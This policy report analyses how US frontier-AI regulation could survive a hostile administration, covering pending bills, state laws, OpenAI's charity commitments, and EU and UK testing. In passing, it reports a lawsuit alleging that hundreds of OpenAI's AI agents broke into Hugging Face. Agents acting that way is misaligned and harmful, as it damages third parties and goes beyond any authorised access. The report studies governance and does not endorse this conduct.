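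In March 2025 Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of the reasons the statute allows. Slaughter sued, and a judge ordered her reinstatement. On 22 September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let her dismissal take effect. It also agreed to consider whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and whether a court can reinstate a dismissed official at all. Most of the justices sounded ready to side with the president when they heard the case that December. In a May 2025 order, the Court had suggested that the Federal Reserve might keep its protection from dismissal because of its unusual structure and history, but an AI agency would be unlikely to qualify on those grounds.

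Congress should therefore draft an AI law on the assumption that the president can dismiss whoever runs the regulator. That weakens proposals such as the plan for an independent AI safety agency from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, which Crowell & Moring describe. Having a commission can make it easier for a president to neglect the law, because dismissals can leave the commission with too few members to act. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, he left it with two members, one fewer than it needs to decide cases. Wilcox returned briefly under court orders, but the board could not decide cases for most of the year.

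A single official avoids the problem of missing members but answers directly to the president. Requiring Senate approval would let senators question the nominee and reject one who opposed the law, but it would not stop the president from dismissing that person later or appointing an acting head, as he did with Vought.

### Three bills and a company's draft

Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December 2026, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft. All four would put the Commerce Department in charge, but they differ in what happens if the department does nothing.

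Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, and the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the most detail on how the law would work. It covers models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. All developers of these models would report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. Those spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. Those with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would hire an evaluator licensed by Commerce to judge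 continuously whether their precautions were good enough.

Developers would not need approval to release a model. Under the July version, the commerce secretary could suspend a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

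These limits would have helped Anthropic in June 2026, when it got no findings, no hearing and no end date. The July bill would also have made this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still have claimed a different reason, such as use by foreign military intelligence, which it did cite in its June letter. A drawback of the expiry dates is that a new secretary could end every restriction just by waiting 90 days.

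A hostile administration could also shrink the law's coverage. The July text lets Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Treasury used a similar power in March 2025 on the Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law that required most small companies to report who owned them. An interim rule exempted every American company, which cut the number covered from about 32 million to roughly 12,000. The FRONTIER text is stricter because Commerce would have to take public comments and then set the threshold at the level that best covers the models posing catastrophic risk. A challenger could argue in court that a threshold covering no models failed that test.

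Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model. As in the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would do the testing. A developer whose application Commerce refused could ask a court to review the decision under ordinary administrative law, but nobody outside the companies would have an obvious case if Commerce approved every application.

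If developers needed approval to release new models, an administration that understaffed the licensing office would block their releases. Developers would then have good reason to demand a working office, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they could carry on without one. Drug companies faced similar delays around 1990 because of slow reviews at the Food and Drug Administration, and in 1992 they accepted a law that charged them fees to pay for more reviewers. But companies might press for quick approval and care little about careful testing.

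The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. (Senator Mark Warner has a different proposal with the same name.) Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. CAISI would place evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research.

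Most of this depends on officials choosing to act. CAISI may limit the pace of development but need not, and a new administration could recall the evaluators. The secretary would get the power to halt models almost immediately, but most other measures would wait eighteen months, so Commerce might still be writing the standards at the handover. Liability would last best. Developers would be liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, so someone whose systems a model had broken into could sue without waiting for Commerce.

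Under Anthropic's draft bill, a leaked copy of which *Politico* published on 16 October, Commerce could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft does not mention the harm of failing to block it.

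Anthropic's draft would also bar Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. It would override state laws on frontier models, though after criticism Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise that wording. Anthropic's position has since changed, and Amodei's outline of 30 November would let the government block models found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

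| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Anthropic's October draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators inside companies | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Does release need approval? | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal standards | No |
| Who can stop a model | Commerce secretary, by a temporary order in the July text | Commerce, by refusing approval | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
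| What a court does | Reviews orders against developers | Can review refusals | Hears claims against developers for harm | Decides whether to stop the model |
| What a hostile administration could leave undone | Licensing evaluators, issuing orders | Careful review before approval | Sending evaluators, writing standards, limiting the pace | Going to court |

### Deadlines

Congress can order an agency to act by a date, and the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. This works best for specific tasks. The 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires it to run a free telephone line for complaints, and Jackson's injunction required it to keep the line running. Congress also required the bureau to collect data on lending to small businesses but set no date. The bureau published its rule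 only in March 2023, after a group of California community organisations had sued in 2019 and won a timetable in a settlement.

The July FRONTIER text sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of rules. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, the rules would be due from Commerce in January 2028, early enough to escape a quick cancellation under the Congressional Review Act after the handover. Commerce could still miss the deadline, because Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, as the Associated Press reports, and his officials might be in no hurry.

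An agency that misses a deadline usually faces no automatic consequence, and a lawsuit to enforce the deadline can take years. Congress used a better method in 1984, frustrated with the Environmental Protection Agency's slow work on hazardous waste. It banned companies from burying untreated waste in landfills if the agency had not set treatment standards by certain dates. The waste industry then needed the agency to finish on time. The agency issued the last batch of standards on 8 May 1990, the day of the final deadline.

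Under the FRONTIER text, large developers must publish safety frameworks and pay for a first audit within a year of enactment, whether or not Commerce has finished its rules. They can choose any competent and financially independent auditor. But only an evaluator with a Commerce licence can do the continuous assessments. If Commerce never wrote the licensing rules, no evaluator could qualify, and the largest developers would escape the strictest duty in the bill. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that lets unlicensed evaluators do the assessments until the rules exist, provided they meet the bill's own tests of independence.

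A deadline constrains companies only to the extent that they expect to be penalised for missing it. The TikTok law set a fixed date and a very large fine, but Apple and Google complied for less than four weeks.

### Lawsuits by outsiders

If the law had let someone other than the attorney general sue Apple and Google, Bondi's letters would not have been enough to bring TikTok back to their app stores. Congress has often allowed such suits. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, people affected by illegal pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, and a court can impose fines payable to the Treasury. They can sue without persuading a judge to review the government's inaction, which courts usually refuse to do.

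The bureau's case shows why it is better to let people sue the company than the government. The union and consumer groups had to sue the government, and they spent almost a year arguing about whether they could challenge Vought's decisions at all, an argument that a borrower suing a lender doesn't face.

The July FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who sign up seek penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation. The SAFE draft would go further by letting private victims sue, but only after a model had harmed them, and they would have to prove which model did it. They could do little about a missing audit or a late safety framework, which injures nobody in particular, unless Congress also gave specified people a right to the information, for instance by letting a developer's customers demand its audit report.

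Companies dislike provisions that allow private lawsuits most, with some reason. Lawyers can bring weak cases to extract settlements, and judges in different states may reach different conclusions about the same model. A bill that allowed broad private lawsuits would also lose Republican votes it needs. Limiting suits to clear breaches, such as failing to publish a required report, would answer much of the objection and still cover the duties that an administration could most easily stop enforcing.

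### Decisions given to a court

Anthropic's draft gives the decision to a judge, which protects developers from officials much better than it protects the public from officials who neglect to enforce the law. The judge cannot act until Commerce files a case, and an administration that opposed the law would never file one, leaving nothing to appeal. The TikTok law had the same weakness. The Supreme Court upheld it, but compliance depended on the Justice Department enforcing it.

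There is still a good argument for involving a judge. In June 2026 one cabinet secretary took two models offline worldwide without presenting any findings. A judge who had to see the evidence first might have stopped or narrowed the shutdown, and judges can issue emergency orders within a day. Hashim mainly objects that the draft tilts the judge's decision towards the developer, which Congress could correct by requiring the judge to weigh the danger of leaving the model available.

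To guard against neglect as well, Congress would have to let somebody other than Commerce start the case, most obviously the evaluators. Under the July FRONTIER text, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary only has to consider the warning. Congress could let the evaluator ask a judge for a temporary halt if the secretary had not replied within, say, ten days. Developers would worry about a mistaken or hostile evaluator, although the evaluator would be risking its licence. A milder rule would require the secretary to send each warning to Congress with a written answer. The July bill has Commerce report to Congress on the orders it issues, but those reports would not cover warnings the secretary ignored.

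### Funding outside the yearly budget

Agencies normally need Congress to approve their funding every year, so Congress can stop their work by withholding a single year's money. Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from this by letting it draw what it needed from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement by seven votes to two in May 2024. Nine months later Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, requested no money. The arrangement protected the bureau's funding from Congress but still depended on its director to request it.

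The special funding did not fully protect the bureau from Congress either. In July 2025 Republicans used a budget bill, which needed no Democratic votes, to cut the cap from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses to 6.5%. Still, the funding gave Jackson something definite to enforce when the administration tried to let the money run out. An automatic transfer of a fixed sum, with no request from the director, would have been a stronger protection.

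None of this helps an agency that starts with no money. The July FRONTIER text creates a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in a single line of its definitions, according to *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill authorises no budget, whereas an earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It also gives no special power to hire experts at higher pay and allows only very limited fees. Without money, the office would probably miss its 180-day deadlines even under officials who wanted to meet them. Wiblin suggests that Congress attach money for CAISI to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the one that funds the government, but that money would last only as long as the budget it came in.

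Even money that Congress has approved may go unspent. In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. He made the request so late that the money would expire before Congress had to respond. The Supreme Court let him withhold it that September, reasoning that the aid groups suing him probably had no right to enforce the budget law he was accused of breaking.

Fees from developers would be a better source of funding than either. Cutting the regulator's budget would then save taxpayers nothing, and a company waiting for approval would want the regulator to have enough staff. This works for the Food and Drug Administration, which gets close to half its money from the companies it regulates. When the health department announced 3,500 job cuts there in 2025, it said they would not affect drug reviewers. But Congress still has to release those fees each year. Companies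 also pay them willingly because they want approvals, and under a law without approvals, like the FRONTIER Act, a developer would be paying for inspections it might prefer to do without.

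## Oversight held by US states and by other governments

A president can dismiss the head of a federal AI regulator but not the attorney general of California. Voters in California, New York and Delaware elect their attorneys general in midterm years, so the winners in November 2026 will hold office until around January 2031, two years into the next presidency. Similarly, the Minneapolis police agreement with Minnesota outlasted the federal one because the Justice Department had never been a party to the state agreement.

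The Constitution also limits what federal officials can do to a state's laws. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on states legalising sports betting, holding that Congress cannot tell state legislatures what to enact. Congress can regulate companies itself and bar states from adding their own rules, and agencies can sometimes do the same under powers Congress has given them. The president has no general power to cancel a state law, so an administration that wants to weaken one needs a new statute, a favourable judgment, or enough pressure to make the state change it.

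### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines catastrophic risk using the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage as the FRONTIER Act.

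New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to model it on California's law and reduce the fines.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
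| Who oversees the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the fine | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

California's SB 53 has a clause that could help a federal duty outlast the administration that created it. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's, if the federal rule is about as strict. A company that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rule also breaks California law. California's attorney general could therefore penalise the company even if a president stopped enforcing the federal rule, provided Congress had left SB 53 in place.

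Both laws depend on one official to seek fines, as the TikTok law did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. The group can publicise its allegation but cannot sue under SB 53, and employees can sue only over retaliation for raising safety concerns.

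California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July incident in which its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

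General laws like these may be the most durable tools the states have, because Congress is much more likely to override a state's AI statute than its law against deceiving customers. Other states are using the same approach. Eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October under their laws on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. However, general laws give developers less guidance than a list of duties, because a court has to decide afterwards what they require.

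### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's supervises charities with assets in the state. Both let the plan proceed in October 2025 subject to conditions, so OpenAI received something close to a conditional licence under charity law.

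The main conditions were:

- The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

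California put its conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI. Under the text published by the California Attorney General (2025), the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes over it. The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. A new attorney general would therefore inherit it, and the federal government has no say.

The memorandum is still easier to end than a court-approved settlement like Baltimore's police decree, because a future California attorney general and OpenAI could end it with an exchange of letters. It also lists no penalties, so a judge would have to devise a remedy for a breach.

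OpenAI could also weaken the arrangement without breaking its terms. The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up. The attorney general would probably get the 21 days' notice that the memorandum requires before a change of control. But the memorandum provides no veto, so the attorney general would have to go to court under charity law to stop the change. For material changes to the safety committee's powers, the nonprofit owes only "advance notice". Delaware's announcement lists similar commitments but not how the state would enforce them. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that both attorneys general made their non-objection depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

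The nonprofit has met at least one condition narrowly. It had a year to find a second director who would stay off the company's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, points out that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. These directors would decide whether to give up control.

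Delaware and California have both kept watching OpenAI. Baker (2026) reported in November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had served an investigative subpoena on the company after the Hugging Face attack. California had served its own subpoena before suing.

### The order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to replace differing state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, list its main instructions:

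- The attorney general must create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- Agencies must consider withholding discretionary grants from states that have such laws, unless the states sign binding agreements not to enforce them.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law overrides state rules that make AI models change truthful answers.

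In the order, Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation, but to leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that her memo named interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations among the grounds for challenge. Both grounds are hard to win on. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, although most of the pork came from other states. There are also few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* adds that creating the task force does not change companies' duties under state law.

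The federal government's first case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case fifteen days later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies guard against unintended racial disparities while exempting programmes that promote diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's statement did not mention the task force, and that Commerce had not yet published its list of onerous laws, due on 11 March.

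No court ruled on the claim. Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with a version based on notices to consumers. The state had already postponed the original once and its governor had doubted it from the start, so the lawsuit was probably only part of the reason. The equal protection argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which doesn't deal with discrimination. Developers might have a better claim that the reports it requires violate their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderated content.

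On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted two to zero to seek comments on its draft statement. Under the draft, federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such authority. At the end of November neither effort had produced a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

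The order can end as easily as Biden's did. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) notes that the Democrats' midterm victory left the order and the task force in place. The next president could still cancel both on the first day. A state's agreement not to enforce an AI law might last longer, because a state that signed one in return for a grant could remain bound until the grant ended or federal officials released it.

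### Preemption in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws much more securely than Trump can, and it has considered doing so several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would override state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

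The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States would keep their general laws, so Bonta could probably still bring a case like the one against OpenAI. Trahan's November revision would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

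Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill requiring safety protocols and incident reports. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but objects to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI". On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that differing definitions and duties are hardest on small companies, some of which might leave a state. This is a real burden, although the $500 million revenue threshold keeps most small companies out of the strictest parts of SB 53.

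Federal preemption is unlikely before 2029 unless the parties compromise. A Democratic Congress has little reason to send Trump a broad ban on state rules, and he has little reason to sign a federal minimum standard that protects the state laws his order targets. States may act faster than Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, the midterms gave Democrats 30 governorships and new attorneys general in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

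### California's vehicle emissions waiver

States currently need no federal permission to regulate AI. For car emissions they do, and California's experience shows how such a permission can fail. Since 1967 federal law has barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles. California was already regulating exhaust by then, so the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the ban for it, except in three cases:

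- California was arbitrary in judging that its standards, taken together, protect people at least as well as the federal ones.
- It does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- They conflict with the Act's own requirements, for example because carmakers would not have enough time to develop the technology.

Since 1977 other states have been able to copy California's vehicle emission standards. The Environmental Protection Agency has granted California dozens of waivers. It refused one on greenhouse gases in 2008 but granted it the next year, after Obama took office.

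| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January 2013 | Obama's EPA grants a waiver for rules on greenhouse gases and sales of electric cars |
| September 2019 | Trump's EPA withdraws those parts of the waiver |
| March 2022 | Biden's EPA restores them |
| 2023 and 2024 | Biden's EPA grants three more waivers, two for trucks and one for a plan to end sales of most new petrol cars by 2035 |
| June 2025 | Trump signs resolutions of Congress cancelling the three newer waivers |

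The 2019 withdrawal of California's waiver was the first ever. The Clean Air Act does not provide for withdrawing a waiver, but the Environmental Protection Agency argued that the power to grant one implied a power to reconsider it. It also argued that climate change was a global problem, not a condition peculiar to California. California and more than twenty other states sued. The courts had not ruled when Biden took office, and his administration took fourteen months to restore the waiver.

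A waiver has an obvious defender, unlike the safety conditions in a company's licence, because its holder is a regulator that wants to keep regulating. California therefore had both the right to sue and a reason to. It had also protected part of its policy before the withdrawal. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to meet a compromise standard nationwide, whatever the federal government did. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into the four companies that September and closed it without action five months later. The companies formalised the arrangement in binding agreements in 2020, so part of California's policy lasted while the waiver was gone.

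In 2025 Republicans in Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel California's waivers, which made them harder to restore. The EPA had always treated waivers as orders, which the act does not cover, and had never sent them to Congress. Trump's EPA sent the three newer ones as rules. The Government Accountability Office advised that they were not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed, but Republican senators still voted 51 to 44 to cancel the petrol car waiver. Congress could even act on a truck waiver that was two years old, because its 60 days to do so began only once the waiver was submitted.

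California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions, arguing that Congress had misused the Congressional Review Act. A clause in the act bars courts from reviewing actions taken under it. The act also bans reissuing cancelled rules, so a Democratic president could not simply restore the waivers as Biden restored an earlier one in 2022. That earlier waiver was not among the three Congress cancelled, and California could fall back on its older car standards.

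California's agreement with truck makers did not hold up as well as the one with carmakers. In 2023 the main manufacturers promised to follow the state's truck rules even if it lost the power to impose them. Four of them sued to escape the deal in August 2025, after the state lost its federal waivers, and a federal judge blocked California from enforcing it that autumn. OpenAI's memorandum should be safer, because California's authority over charities does not depend on a federal waiver.

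The waivers also show a risk for federal AI licences. Lawyers would normally treat a licence for one developer as an order, which the Congressional Review Act does not cover. If a bare majority of senators can decide that an order is a rule, a new president and a supportive Congress could cancel a licence granted years earlier and bar the agency from issuing a similar one. Congress could better preserve strict state AI rules by leaving them in force, as Trahan's floor would, than by banning them and letting Commerce grant exceptions.

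### The European Union

The EU's AI Act does not depend on any American official. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

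The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and test a model. It can also order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the European market, and it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Changing the Act normally takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. This process is slow, but the EU has already used it to delay parts of the Act. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators agreed on one the following May. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The start of enforcement for general-purpose models did not change.

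American officials can still influence oversight in Europe. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, which gives the Commission a reason to use its powers gently. The Commerce Department could also require an American developer to get an export licence before letting European officials inspect a model, which would leave the company unable to satisfy both governments.

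### The block on British testing

Britain's AI Security Institute is more exposed to a change of government because no act of Parliament created it. It is part of a government department, and ministers could close or redirect it without a vote. It also has no statutory power to demand access to models, so it relies on developers to provide them voluntarily.

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the United States, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

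Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". OpenAI gave the institute access to GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that officials had not applied the policy consistently, or that US testers had finished with that model first.

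The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. Asked how long this would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports.

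No American law had forbidden the companies to share the models, and no British law entitled the institute to see them. The White House could make the same request again at any time. Britain's planned amendments to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not prevent that, because they concern how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Parliament could require developers to submit their models for testing before selling them in Britain. That would give the institute a legal right to test the models, but the US Commerce Department could still require a licence for the transfer, and a developer refused one would have to delay or abandon its British launch.

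## How long orders and agencies last, and whether they should be hard to end

Political scientists have found that American presidents leave most of their predecessors' executive orders alone, but that more than half of the American agencies created in the fifty years after the Second World War no longer existed by the end of 1997. Neither finding fits a small AI testing office well. The reasons behind them are more useful for judging which arrangements might survive the change of administration in January 2029.

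### Executive orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower asked why some executive orders last longer than others. She applied survival analysis to orders issued between 1937 and 2013, estimating the risk that a president would revoke an order in a given year if none had already done so.

Presidents had revoked about a quarter of the orders. Knowt's study notes, *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, put the risk of revocation about 20% lower for orders issued under divided government, when the president's opponents held at least part of Congress, and about 30% lower for orders that rested on a recent statute. The risk was higher when a president of the other party was in office. Thrower's explanation is that a president who faces a hostile Congress writes a more moderate order, which the next president minds less. Executive Order 14409 has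 neither advantage, since Trump signed it while Republicans controlled both chambers and it cites no statute.

These estimates are less reliable than they look. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, reran the study and found errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. One order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 revoked more than 360 obsolete orders, about 23% of all revocations. Correcting the errors changed the results little, but the estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or unclear depending on which other factors they controlled for. The result that held up best was that presidents revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with.

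In their own analysis, which runs to January 2021, presidents revoked about 11% of orders during the next full presidential term, and a successor from the other party raised the chance of revocation by four or five percentage points. Trump's order probably has less than the 85% chance of surviving that these figures imply, because most orders deal with matters few voters have heard of, and presidents now revoke more of them at once. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later paper by Thrower, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama nine of Bush's, and Trump eleven of Obama's. In January 2025 Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and other actions in one day.

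An order can also be changed without being revoked. In the same paper, Thrower counts half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 as altered in some way, including 21% that a president amended. Presidents altered fewer orders when Congress was hostile or when public disapproval of them was high.

Some orders last because revoking them would achieve little. Presidents revoked 21% of orders that moved, gave away or set aside government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. In 2015, for example, Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the Pentagon had lent to local police. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but by then the military had scrapped much of the equipment, and one state's National Guard had destroyed old vehicles in target practice. An order that only asks officials to test models leaves much less behind, mainly whatever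 they publish.

### Agencies and programmes

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the old belief that government agencies never die. David Lewis used the US government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although Lewis's text gives 62%. He then estimated what changed an agency's yearly risk of termination:

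| Circumstance | Effect on the yearly risk |
| --- | --- |
| The president's party differs from that of the president in office when the agency began | About 67% higher |
| One party holds the White House and Congress | About twice as high |
| Congress created the agency by statute | About half as high |
| Its founders designed it to be temporary | Between three and four times as high |
| It has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

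An agency's risk of being ended more than tripled if one party had full control when it was created and the other party later gained full control. An AI office that Congress set up in 2027 or 2028 would avoid most of that increase, because a Democratic Congress and a Republican president would both have agreed to it.

Federal programmes end fairly often too. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 programmes that the government established between 1971 and 2003. According to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, they found high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, and even higher rates when control of Congress changed parties. Eliminations jumped in Reagan's first year.

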